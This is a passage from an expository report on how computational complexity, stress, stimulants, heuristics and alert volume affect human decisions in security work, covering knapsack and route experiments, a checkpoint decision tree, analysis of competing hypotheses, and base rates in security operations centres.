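The same approach works for other problems. For a knapsack, constrainedness depends on how large the target value is compared with the total value of all the items, and on what share of their total weight the knapsack can carry. For the travelling-salesperson problem, it depends on how short the route has to be. If 20 cities lie at random on a map 1,000 units square, a route of 4,430 units is nearly always possible, a route of 3,180 almost never is, and the chances are even at about 3,800.

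Typical-case complexity describes a whole class of instances, but some instances in a hard class are easy. Instance complexity measures the difficulty of a single instance. For a knapsack problem, it is the gap between the target value and the best achievable value, divided by the total value of all the items. Despite the name, a lower number means a harder instance.

In the patching example, the three patches together would remove 33 units of risk, and the best plan that fits removes 20. If a manager asks for a plan that removes 13 units, the instance complexity is 7/33, or 0.21, and patch A alone is enough. If the manager asks for 21, the instance complexity is 1/33, or 0.03. No plan that fits removes that much, but the planner has to rule out every selection to be sure.

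The drawback is that calculating the gap requires finding the best plan first. A researcher can do this easily for a six-item puzzle. But an organisation that wanted to send its hardest decisions to a computer could not use the gap to identify them, because it would have to solve them all first.

### More time and worse answers

Pablo Franco and Karlo Doroc led an experiment, which Murawski summarises, testing whether these measures predict human performance on three quite different tasks. They recruited 47 people aged 18 to 35. Twenty-four solved satisfiability puzzles presented as light bulbs and switches. Each bulb had three switches beneath it, and participants had to decide whether some setting of the switches would turn on every bulb. The other 23 saw maps and had to decide whether a route within a given length could connect all the cities.

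The researchers compared the results with an earlier experiment in which people had to say whether any selection from six items would reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. All three tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would be right half the time. Half of the instances in each task were near the threshold.

| Task | Size | Time limit | Mean accuracy | Effect of high complexity on accuracy | Odds of a right answer, hard compared with easy |
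|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesperson | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% | −2.10 | 0.12 |
| Satisfiability | 5 variables | 110 seconds | 87% | −1.58 | 0.21 |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% | −1.33 | 0.27 |

The effects in the fifth column come from logistic regressions, which estimate changes in the logarithm of the odds. Raising *e* to the power of each number gives the ratio in the last column. For the maps, high complexity cut the odds of a right answer to about an eighth. Someone who got 96 per cent of the easy maps right (odds of 24 to 1) would get 75 per cent of the hard ones right (odds of about 2.9 to 1).

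The averages are similar because the researchers used pilot tests to adjust the sizes and time limits of the map and light-bulb puzzles so that they would be neither too easy nor too hard. The sizes are more informative than the averages. People handled 20 cities in 40 seconds about as well as five true-or-false variables in 110 seconds, perhaps because a map lets them see at a glance that a route doubles back on itself.

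People spent longer on the hard instances and still did worse on them. In the light-bulb and map tasks, where participants could answer as soon as they liked, instances near the threshold took an estimated 16 and 5 seconds longer, respectively. The extra time did not necessarily make people's answers worse, because hard instances both slowed people down and caused mistakes. People might have made more mistakes if they had hurried.

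In these experiments, answers that took longer were more likely to be wrong, so the effort behind a decision can be a misleading sign of its quality. A supervisor in a security operations centre, for example, may trust an analyst's decision more because the analyst spent twice as long as usual on the case.

Adding conditions to the light-bulb task put more information on the screen and made people slower, even after the researchers controlled for typical-case complexity, but had no clear effect on accuracy. The most tightly constrained puzzles, with 35 conditions, took longer than those near the threshold, but people got them right more often. The amount of information on a display may therefore be a poor predictor of which decisions people get wrong.

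Instance complexity predicted mistakes well in two of the three tasks. It accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in accuracy between maps and 47 per cent between knapsacks, but only 17 per cent between light-bulb puzzles. This may be partly because every solvable light-bulb puzzle scores zero on this measure, so it can't separate the easy ones from the hard ones. A simpler measure, the number of solutions, worked in all three tasks. People gave the right answer more often when a solvable instance had more solutions.

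Participants were evidently ruling out whole groups of options at once, as a planner does who notices that two patches can't both fit and stops considering any plan with both. They gave up sooner, and were more accurate, on maps where the target was far out of reach. If they had simply tried combinations until they got tired, all the unsolvable instances would have taken about equally long.

### Beliefs, rules and credit cards

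People solving these puzzles have all the facts, but an analyst usually has to judge how likely something is. Some of these judgements can also require more computation than others. Murawski describes an experiment led by Zhongyu Xu, not yet published, in which participants revised their beliefs as new evidence arrived. When the revision required more computation, their beliefs were further from the correct ones, and they made worse decisions based on them.

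Ba, Bohren and Imas (2025) found similar evidence in *The Role of Representational and Computational Complexity in Belief Formation*, which compared how people revise their beliefs in simple and complex environments. When nothing in the evidence stands out, people tend to underreact to it, and they do so more in complex environments. In the earlier example of a server with a 5 per cent chance of compromise, a burst of alerts should raise an analyst's estimate to 24 per cent. An analyst who underreacts might raise it only to 12 per cent and close the case.

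Intelligence analysts also have to work out the rule behind a pattern. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports two experiments on this, with 40 and 220 people. Participants did worse when the rules were more complex, and thought for longer about the harder problems. Those who got a problem wrong often gave the same wrong answer. A second analyst who reviews the first one's work may therefore repeat the mistake instead of catching it.

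The effect also appears with real products. Murawski reports that in a project led by Michelle Lee, people had to pick the better of two credit cards whose features came from cards on the market. In the harder cases, they did little better than chance. Neither inattention nor a lack of financial knowledge explained the results. A decision can therefore be hard even when there are only two options.

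### Stress, memory load and stimulants

Security staff often decide under pressure. If stress uses up some of a person's mental capacity, one would expect it to harm the hardest decisions most. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski tested this in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (2025) with 42 volunteers, mostly students, who each took part on two days.

On one day, participants had to give a speech persuading a panel to hire them for their dream job, then count down from 2,047 in steps of 17, while two supposed experts watched. On the other day, they talked about their hobbies and counted up in steps of 15 without an audience. After each session, they answered 72 yes-or-no knapsack questions, each with eight items and a 40-second limit. The researchers measured the stress hormone cortisol in participants' saliva.

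Most of the analysis covers the 27 people whose cortisol clearly rose. They got 89.7 per cent of the easy questions right and 69.4 per cent of the hard ones. A typical rise in cortisol (one standard deviation) lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. In this experiment, at least, the difficulty of the question affected accuracy far more than stress did.

It is unclear whether stress harms performance more on hard questions. Among the 27 people whose cortisol rose, performance fell about as much on easy questions as on hard ones. In the full sample, it fell mainly on hard questions, but only by one of the three measures of stress that the researchers tried. Doroc and colleagues suggest that stress may affect something people need for every decision, such as the ability to control their attention. They concede that 27 people may have been too few to reveal a difference.

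The same rise in cortisol lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on the 36 per cent of questions where people ran out of time, and made no significant difference on the rest. Stressed people who ran out of time tended to answer "no", and their accuracy fell to near chance on questions where a solution existed. An air battle manager who reacted the same way would report that no workable plan existed when one did.

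*Stressed and rushed?*, the researchers' article for general readers in Pursuit, says that stress had little or no effect without time pressure. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers had not planned to analyse separately the questions on which people ran out of time, and they did not test different time limits. People ran out of time on questions they were already finding difficult, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

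Extra load on working memory (what people can hold in mind at once) seems to do similar harm. In another unpublished experiment that Murawski describes, participants under this load made worse decisions on both easy and hard knapsack problems.

If load and stress impair people's decisions, drugs that increase motivation might improve them. Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one in each of four sessions at least a week apart. Neither the volunteers nor the testers knew what each capsule contained. Ninety minutes after taking a capsule, each volunteer began testing, which included two attempts at each of the eight knapsack problems.

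The drugs made people work harder without making them more successful. Volunteers on methylphenidate spent almost as long on the easiest knapsacks as they did on the hardest ones after taking a placebo. They also made about six more moves per attempt, and those on dextroamphetamine made about seven more. Modafinil had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. The drugs did not significantly change how often people found the best load, and the loads they submitted were worth slightly less.

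On the drugs, people searched less systematically, so each move achieved less. Their first full knapsack shared fewer items with the best one, which matters because people tend to stick with their early choices. People whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while the less productive improved. The volunteers took the capsules in the morning, so the experiment does not show what a stimulant would do for someone exhausted at the end of a night shift.

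### Judging one's own performance

An operator who knows which decisions are beyond them can ask for help. In *Estimating self-performance when making complex decisions*, Lu, Murawski and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how well they had done on easy and hard knapsack problems. People did worse on the hard problems and rated their own performance lower, so they had some sense of their limits. They were also willing to pay more to attempt more of the kinds of problems they thought they did well on.

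Telling people whether they were right didn't change how well they did, but it did change how well they thought they did. Without feedback, people rated themselves lower on the easy knapsacks, while their ratings for the hard ones stayed the same. On simpler tasks, such as judging what is on a screen, the lack of feedback lowered people's ratings whatever the difficulty. *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* (2019) also reports that people underestimate themselves on simple tasks without feedback. A SOC analyst who closes an alert may never learn whether it was a real attack, and so could underestimate themselves on routine cases and ask for help they don't need.

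Knowing roughly which kinds of task are hard does not necessarily help people judge individual cases. In the stress experiment, Doroc and colleagues asked participants after every question how difficult it had been. The ratings were only weakly related to the amount of computation the question required, although participants were less accurate on the questions they rated as harder. An operator who finds a case difficult therefore has some reason to pass it on, but operators who rely on that feeling will miss many of the cases they should pass on.

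Murawski reports an experiment in which people became more confident as they worked through a series of knapsack problems, although they were not getting any better. In another experiment, still unpublished, people over 65 did worse than people under 36, especially on the easier instances. The older group took longer but explored fewer options, and were more overconfident. Lower scores on tests of memory and reasoning, rather than age itself, explained most of the gap.

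### How far the results apply to security

These puzzles are so small that a computer can go through every selection of six items in less than a millionth of a second. People start to make mistakes on problems far smaller than those that are hard for a computer, and many decisions that are too hard for a person are easy for software. It is less clear how people's performance changes as problems grow to a realistic size, because people may then break a problem into parts or use a spreadsheet, neither of which these experiments allowed.

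The participants also worked alone. In the 2016 experiment, each person looked at an average of 3.6 per cent of the possible selections for an instance, but all 20 together covered 42.1 per cent. For every instance, at least one person found the best load, and found it quickly. That person might not have realised it was the best, but the group could have identified it by comparing their loads and adding up the values. This only works when a group can easily tell which proposal is better, and intelligence analysts with rival explanations have no such total to compare.

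Typical-case complexity is also limited because it describes instances with randomly chosen numbers, while real patches and air raids have patterns that an experienced person may recognise. Most of the volunteers were young adults with no special training. They solved unfamiliar puzzles whose outcomes were certain once they had the answer, and nobody was trying to mislead them.

Like security staff, chess players have experience and face an opponent. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied what leads players to make mistakes, using several million recorded games. They looked at positions that computers have solved completely, so they could tell for certain whether a move was an error. The difficulty of the position predicted errors much better than the player's skill or the time available. This suggests that training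 does not remove the effect of difficulty, although chess players, unlike network defenders, can see the whole board.

Some evidence also comes from people who make emergency decisions for a living. *Heightened SAM- and HPA-axis activity during acute stress impairs decision-making* (van Herk, Schilder and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on acute stress, describes a laboratory experiment in which military personnel under moderate stress more often mistook friends for enemies and fired on them. Paramedics made more errors in medical tasks after a highly stressful event, and police communicators made more errors in a complex mental task. These experiments varied stress, not the amount of computation, so they can't show whether trained people also do worst on the most tightly constrained decisions.

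## Whether rules of thumb get people around hard problems

Few people outside a laboratory look for the exact best plan. They use heuristics, and many psychologists and economists believe that these bring them so close to the best answer that the problem's hardness matters little. Yadav, Hsu and colleagues (2022) call this the Approximation Conjecture in *How Well Can Humans Approximate Optimality in Computationally Hard Problems?* The best evidence for heuristics comes from cases where people lack information, so it is much weaker evidence about cases where they lack computation.

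### Why a simple rule can predict better

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that heuristics are more than an easy substitute for proper calculation. On his view, which he calls ecological rationality, a rule is rational if it suits the environment in which someone uses it. His best-known example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) tested it by using it to judge which of two cities has more people.

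To use take-the-best, a person ranks the cues by how often each one points to the right answer when it distinguishes between the two options. They then look at the top cue. If it favours one option, they choose that option and ignore the remaining cues. If it doesn't, they go to the next cue.

Suppose a SOC analyst wants to know which of two alerts is more likely to be a real attack. From best to worst, the cues are a connection to a known malicious address, use of an administrator's account, and activity at night. Alert X involves an administrator's account at night, and alert Y involves only the malicious address. An analyst using take-the-best would pick Y because it has the best cue, while one who counted cues would pick X because it has two.

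Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe a comparison between take-the-best and multiple regression, a statistical method that weights every cue and adds up the results. The comparison used 20 real data sets, and one task was to predict which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Each method learned from half the data and predicted the other half. Regression fitted the first half better, but take-the-best predicted the second half better and used an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for regression.

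The explanation is that prediction error has three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation in outcomes that no method can predict. A flexible method can have low bias, but when data are scarce it also fits chance features of the sample, which raises its variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrated this by fitting curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London. More flexible curves fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the temperatures on other days. A SOC that has confirmed only 30 intrusions and estimates separate weights for a dozen cues runs the same risk.

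Simple rules usually have little or no advantage. Keller and Katsikopoulos's *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research* reports a tie on the same 20 data sets, with both methods right 76 per cent of the time. The two accounts probably differ because some tests let the methods use the original numbers, while others allowed only yes-or-no versions. In a later comparison on 51 data sets, a modern form of regression scored 79 per cent and the best simple rule 78 per cent. In 30 classification problems, the best complex method led by four percentage points when it had plenty of data to learn from, and by one when it had little.

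### Three questions at a checkpoint

Keller and Katsikopoulos also designed a rule for soldiers who must decide whether an approaching vehicle carries a suicide attacker. It is a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of questions in which every question can settle the matter:

1. Is there more than one person in the vehicle? If so, treat it as civilian.
2. If the driver is alone, do they ignore signals to slow down, stop or move aside? If so, treat the vehicle as hostile.
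3. If the driver obeys, is there any other sign of a threat, such as a match with an intelligence report? If so, treat the vehicle as hostile. Otherwise, treat it as civilian.

The tree's first question came from military experts, who reasoned that insurgents would not waste two attackers on one car. The researchers then applied the finished tree to 1,060 reports of incidents in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2009. Seven of the incidents were suicide attacks. In the other 1,053, the people in the vehicles were harmless, and soldiers injured or killed 204 civilians.

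The tree would have classified 78 of the harmless vehicles, each carrying only a driver, as hostile. Keller and Katsikopoulos therefore estimate that it would have cut civilian casualties from 204 to 78. Most of the reduction comes from the first question, because 183 of the casualties came from incidents involving vehicles with several occupants.

This estimate is rough. It counts every misclassified driver as a casualty, which is too pessimistic, but it also assumes that nobody would be hurt in vehicles that the tree classifies as civilian. The researchers would still allow warning shots at those vehicles, and incidents in which soldiers went no further than warning shots produced 33 casualties.

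Nobody can tell how many of the seven attacks the tree would have caught. All the attackers were alone, so the tree would not have cleared them at the first question, but the reports don't include the information needed to answer the other two. Insurgents who learned the rule could also get cleared at the first question by putting two people in a car.

Even so, a statistical model would have had little to learn from. A model trained on the 1,053 harmless incidents would have classified every vehicle as harmless. If the researchers had added the seven attacks, the only usable cue would have been the number of occupants, and the model would have classified every lone driver as an attacker.

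The soldiers in the reports were already using a heuristic. They nearly always escalated when a vehicle ignored their signals and stopped escalating when it obeyed. This rule was even simpler than the tree, and 204 people were hurt or killed while soldiers were using it. Knowing that someone uses a heuristic is therefore little help in predicting how well they will do. In this case, performance depended on which cues the rule used. The soldiers' difficulty was knowing what the driver intended, not computation.

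### Why approximation can be hard too

A problem can be hard even when all the facts are available, because the answer is difficult to work out. Cognitive scientists often describe a mental ability as solving an intractable problem, one that no fast method can solve exactly, and then add that the mind copes by using heuristics. In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) object that a fast heuristic must be solving a different, easier problem, so anyone who invokes one should identify that problem and show that it is easy.

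If P does not equal NP, any fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem must fail on infinitely many instances. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could store the right answers to those instances in a table. The table and the heuristic together would then be a fast exact method, which is impossible for an NP-hard problem under this assumption.

A heuristic's answer is not always close to the best one. Suppose a fast rule for choosing among 40 patches always produced a plan that differed from the best plan by at most two patches. Only 821 plans lie within two changes of any given plan, so a computer could quickly check them all and find the best. The rule and the check together would be a fast exact method. If the problem has no such method, then no fast rule can stay within two patches of the best plan, or within any other fixed number, on every instance.

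This doesn't contradict the guarantees of near-best value for the knapsack problem, because a plan can come close to the best plan's value while sharing few of its patches.

Gigerenzer sometimes describes the mind as having a toolbox of rules, each suited to different cases. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a toolbox doesn't get around hard problems. If, in every case, at least one of a fixed set of fast patching rules were right, a planner could run them all and keep the best plan, and would then have a fast exact method.

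Satisficing may not make a problem easy either. In satisfiability problems where each condition names three different variables, a fast method can always find a combination that meets at least seven-eighths of the conditions. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any larger fixed share is NP-hard, even when some combination meets every condition. A fast method can therefore always reach an aspiration level of 87 per cent but may not reach 88 per cent, and someone choosing a level would have no warning that the higher one could be much harder.

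Restricting the problem can work better than lowering the standard for a solution. For example, if each condition involves only two variables, a computer can quickly decide whether some combination of values meets them all.

Finding a good heuristic can also be hard. *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* (Schmitt and Martignon, 2006) proves that finding the order of cues that best fits a set of examples is NP-complete and that, unless P = NP, no fast method can get within any constant factor of the best order. Take-the-best avoids the problem because it ranks each cue separately. The paper also gives another fast method that provably fits the examples better, but a better fit does not always mean better predictions, as the London temperatures show.

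A heuristic may still do well on the instances people face. Van Rooij and colleagues accept this, but ask for a description of those instances and a reason to think they are easy. That is a fair demand of a scientific explanation, but a patch planner might settle for a good track record, as long as the network doesn't change much.

### How close people get

Yadav and colleagues tested whether people's approximations are worse on problems that are harder to approximate in theory. They gave 24 people three kinds of NP-hard route puzzle, each with ten cities and a 90-second limit. In one, participants looked for the quickest route between two cities within a budget. In the other two, they looked for the quickest tour of all ten cities. Travel times came from map distances in one kind of tour and were random in the other.

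Each participant attempted 24 puzzles of each kind and earned up to $1 per puzzle, depending on how close they came to the best answer. The researchers moved the cities around on the screen so that participants could not judge the distances by eye. Participants did not know that the two kinds of tour differed.

| Puzzle | How close fast methods can guarantee to get | Average score | Best answer found |
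|---|---|---|---|
| Route within a budget | As close as desired, at moderate cost | 0.87 | 56% |
| Tour with map distances | As close as desired, but the cost can rise steeply | 0.83 | 4% |
| Tour with random times | No guarantee | 0.69 | 4% |

The score is the best possible time divided by the time of the submitted route, so a score of 0.69 means a tour that takes about 45 per cent longer than the best. The order of the scores matches the theory. People spent about a minute on each kind of tour, so lack of effort does not explain their worse results on the random tours.

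The budget puzzles are a weak comparison, because their best routes were mostly very short, while a tour had to include every city. The two kinds of tour are more alike, but a tour picked blindly would have scored 0.55 on average with map distances and 0.37 with random travel times. People closed about 61 per cent of the gap between a blind choice and a perfect one on the map tours, and 51 per cent on the random ones. The range of possible tours therefore explains part of the difference in people's scores, but apparently not all of it.

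The theory concerns worst-case guarantees as problems grow, so strictly it makes no prediction about a ten-city problem, where a computer can check all 181,440 tours. Yadav and colleagues suggest that it still predicts average performance because people's methods vary so much that some will suit a given puzzle badly. If the result carries over to security, a person's rough plan is safer for choosing patches than for choosing which exploits to block, where the known guarantees are weak.

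### The best use of limited computation

A third position, resource rationality, judges people against the best that a mind with their abilities could do. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, count thinking itself as a cost. Of all the methods a person could use, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

expected benefit of the decision − cost of the computation

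Suppose a SOC analyst can check an alert in one minute and be wrong 20 per cent of the time, or take ten minutes and be wrong 5 per cent of the time. If a mistake is as bad as losing 20 minutes' work, the analyst loses an average of 5 minutes per alert with the quick check and 11 with the thorough one, counting both the checking and the mistakes. If a mistake is as bad as losing 200 minutes' work, the averages are 41 and 20. The two checks are equally good when a mistake is as bad as losing an hour's work. An analyst who rushes through minor alerts may therefore be using their time well, even though they make more mistakes.

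However, finding the best method also takes computation. The analyst would need to know both error rates for this kind of alert, and working them out takes time that could go to other alerts. Deciding how much time to spend on that requires computation too.

Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution and learning can lead people to good methods over time, so people don't have to search for the best method every time they make a decision. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues reply in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) that intractability can arise in evolution too. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and Wright argue that an explanation has to describe something feasible to compute even if it claims only that people behave as if they had found the best method.

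Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, reviews two decades of research and concludes that people do not appear to set their level of effort in advance when they face a hard choice. Early brain signals are not correlated with how hard the problem will be. People may still adjust their effort as they go, which would fit a weaker form of resource rationality. An employer could also calculate how much effort its analysts should spend, using records of how long alerts take and how often analysts get them wrong, although those records would include only the mistakes it discovered.

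### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experts often seem to skip the computation. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues asked experienced fire commanders how they had made 156 decisions at fires. In about four-fifths of these decisions, the commanders had recognised the situation as a familiar type rather than comparing options, and so knew what to expect, which signs to watch and what usually worked. They then imagined carrying out the usual action. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the action or moved on to the next one that came to mind.

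Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making, a form of satisficing in which experience supplies a good first option. It saves computation when a situation resembles earlier ones, but there is no reason to expect it to give a good answer when familiar elements are combined in an unfamiliar way.

Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgement, set out with Klein to find where they disagreed. In a 2009 article, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must have stable links between the cues the expert can see and what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those links. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

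Air battle managers can meet both conditions in exercises. Aircraft have known speeds and ranges, and a debriefing can show within hours which decisions worked. How far managers can trust the resulting intuitions in a war depends on how closely the enemy resembles the opponents in the exercises.

Baggage screeners see thousands of images, and a search quickly shows them when they have raised a false alarm, but they usually don't find out when they have missed a weapon. Some airports correct for this with software that inserts images of fictional weapons and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them.

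SOC analysts have a similar problem. They can learn to recognise common malware quickly, but may not hear about a stealthy intruder for months, if at all. Soldiers at checkpoints are worse off, because most will never meet an attacker. When a driver ignores a warning and turns out to be harmless, the soldier learns only that this driver was harmless.

Intelligence analysts who forecast what a government will do may wait years for the outcome, which can also be ambiguous. If their own government acts on a warning and prevents an attack, the warning looks like a mistake. The psychologist James Shanteau compared professions in 1992 and put intelligence analysts among the experts who perform poorly and photo interpreters among those who perform well.

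That may be too harsh on intelligence analysts. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports and found that the forecasts were very good at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Senior analysts did better than junior ones, and the forecasts' main fault was too little confidence. The senior analysts may have learned from experience, or better forecasters may have been promoted more often.

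When experts have good intuitions, other people can sometimes use them. *Naturalistic Heuristics for Decision Making* (Keller, Cokely and colleagues, 2010) proposes combining Klein's approach with fast-and-frugal trees, and gives emergency medical diagnosis as an example. The checkpoint tree has a similar origin. Once an expert's cues form an explicit rule, researchers can test it on cases the expert has never seen.

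### Testing a structured analytic technique

Intelligence agencies teach structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to make analysts' reasoning more careful and easier to inspect. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. ACH is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

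ACH is itself a heuristic. With five explanations and 20 reports, the analyst makes 100 separate judgements instead of testing about a million combinations of true and false reports. ACH saves this work by treating each report on its own, so two reports that rely on the same source may count twice. It also discards information by marking evidence only as consistent or inconsistent. Troop movements are consistent with both an exercise and an invasion, so marking them this way doesn't help the analyst choose between the two, even if they are five times as likely before an invasion.

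In 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) by randomly assigning 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. The task was artificial, so the researchers knew the correct probabilities. Analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence on whether ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

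In a 2018 article, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami also compared analysts who had just learned ACH with colleagues who had not. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate. These are small experiments with newly trained analysts. The researchers supplied the hypotheses, so they could not test whether ACH helps analysts think of explanations they would otherwise miss.

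Simple arithmetic helped much more. Exactly one hypothesis had to be true, but many analysts had given probabilities that did not add up to 100 per cent. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then combined them across analysts. Together, the two steps cut the average error by 61 per cent.

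## How alert volume and rare threats overload human attention

An operator can also fail at decisions that are easy one at a time, because there are too many of them or nearly all have the same answer. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and an analyst needs five minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 833 hours, or 104 eight-hour shifts. Nine analysts who did nothing else could check 864 alerts a day, leaving more than 90 per cent unopened.

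### Queues and unopened alerts

Even a team that can keep up on average needs spare capacity, because alerts arrive unevenly. Suppose one analyst can check 12 alerts an hour. In the simplest model from queueing theory, where alerts arrive at random and most checks are short but a few are long, the average number of hours between an alert and a decision is

1 / (alerts the analyst can check per hour − alerts that arrive per hour)

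When six alerts arrive an hour, the average time from alert to decision is 10 minutes. It rises to an hour at 11 alerts and two hours at 11.5, and at 12 the queue grows without limit. At 11.5 alerts an hour, an intruder has about two hours to work before anyone reacts, although a manager may be pleased to see the analyst busy 96 per cent of the time.

In practice, analysts leave some alerts unopened or rush through them. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, define a measure for each:

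uninvestigated rate = alerts that receive no decision / all alerts

decline in decision quality = accuracy at the start of the shift − accuracy now

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and accuracy of analysts who face a long stream of mostly false alerts. Ndichu and colleagues say it begins when any of three measures exceeds what the SOC can tolerate: the share of alerts left uninvestigated, the drop in analysts' accuracy over time, or the share of benign alerts they wrongly label malicious. For example, a team that receives 2,000 alerts and decides on 1,500 has an uninvestigated rate of 25 per cent, and a team whose accuracy falls from 95 to 88 per cent over six hours has a decline of 7 percentage points.

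These three measures don't show what share of real attacks analysts miss. If 1 alert in 10,000 is a real attack, an analyst who closes every alert as harmless without reading it gets a perfect or nearly perfect score on all three. Every alert has a decision, no benign alert has the wrong label, and accuracy is 99.99 per cent. A SOC also needs to measure missed attacks, which is difficult when it sees few attacks and may never hear about the ones it missed. As evidence for the decline in quality, Ndichu and colleagues cite analysts' own impressions and practitioners' reports, which are weaker evidence than measurements.

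### One real attack in 10,000 alerts

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats. Yang, Chen and colleagues measured it at the SOC of an American supercomputing centre in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, using 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022. About 1 in 10,000 alerts was linked to a successful attack.

Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of benign alerts. For a million alerts, the results would be:

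| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Benign alerts | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged alerts are real, so a flag is right about 1 per cent of the time. The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

P(attack | flag) = P(attack) × P(flag | attack) / [P(attack) × P(flag | attack) + P(benign) × P(flag | benign)]

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how common attacks are and assuming that a flag from a 99 per cent accurate filter is 99 per cent likely to be right. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) illustrated the fallacy with a 99 per cent accurate medical test, then applied the same reasoning to a small computer installation. The installation produced a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions, so 2 records in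 100,000 were signs of an intrusion. Even if a detector caught every one of them, two-thirds of its alarms would be real only if it raised false alarms on no more than 1 in 100,000 benign records.

Catching more attacks barely makes the flags more reliable. Even if the filter in the table caught all 100 attacks, only 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false flag rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise this to 9 per cent, and cutting it to 0.01 per cent would raise it to about half.

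A filter can be very useful even if nearly everything it flags is a false alarm. If it flagged about 101 of 10,000 daily alerts, one analyst could check those in slightly more than a shift, whereas checking all 10,000 would take 104 shifts. But the analyst would see about 100 false alerts for every real one. Axelsson thought people would quickly learn to ignore such alarms, even when they had time to check them all. He offered no experimental evidence, though he noted that burglars were said to prefer defeating alarm systems by day, when guards had got used to false alarms.

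The base rate also limits how reliable an analyst's escalations can be. Suppose an analyst checks the flagged alerts, recognises 95 per cent of the real attacks and wrongly escalates 5 per cent of the benign alerts. If the analyst's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, an escalated alert has only a 16 per cent chance of being real.

### What the alerts were about

The SOC that Yang and colleagues studied had nine members and received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day. If all nine had spent eight hours a day only on alerts, they would have had between 2 and 11 seconds for each one. In 2020 the SOC began handling some alerts automatically, for example by blocking the address that caused them.

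At least 27 per cent of the alerts came from attacks that failed. Another 49 per cent were benign triggers, in which the software correctly detected what it was looking for but there was a legitimate explanation. For example, an alert may correctly report an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old program needs it. More accurate detection would not remove such alerts, because the detection was already correct. Someone has to know how the organisation works to recognise them as benign. This may explain why, in earlier interviews that Yang and colleagues describe, 18 SOC staff complained about the number of alerts but not about false positives.

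The figure of 1 in 10,000 amounts to more than 11,000 alerts, but the SOC recorded only 11 successful attacks in the period. In one of them, an intruder got into a database server at 3:42 a.m. and used it to scan other machines and guess passwords, which set off about 1,100 alerts. An analyst who missed one of those alerts had many more chances to notice the attack, but nearly all of them came after the intruder was inside.

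The SOC could not have detected four of the 11 attacks from network alerts, even with more analysts. Eleven attacks are too few to reliably estimate the share that network alerts miss, and the research centre is unusual because its network is partly open to outside scientists. Yang and colleagues also had no access to alerts from individual computers, so they undercounted the total load and may have missed alerts that would have revealed some of the four attacks.

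### Holding the pieces together

To recognise an intrusion, an analyst may have to connect several alerts that arrive hours apart, but working memory holds only a few items. In 1956 George Miller observed that people can usually repeat back about seven digits or words, though they do this partly by rehearsing and grouping them. In 1997 Steven Luck and Edward Vogel prevented most rehearsal and grouping by showing people coloured squares for a tenth of a second and asking, about a second later, whether one had changed colour. People were almost always right with up to three squares and did steadily worse as the number rose from four to twelve. Nelson Cowan concluded in 2001 that adults can hold about four items when they cannot rehearse or group them.

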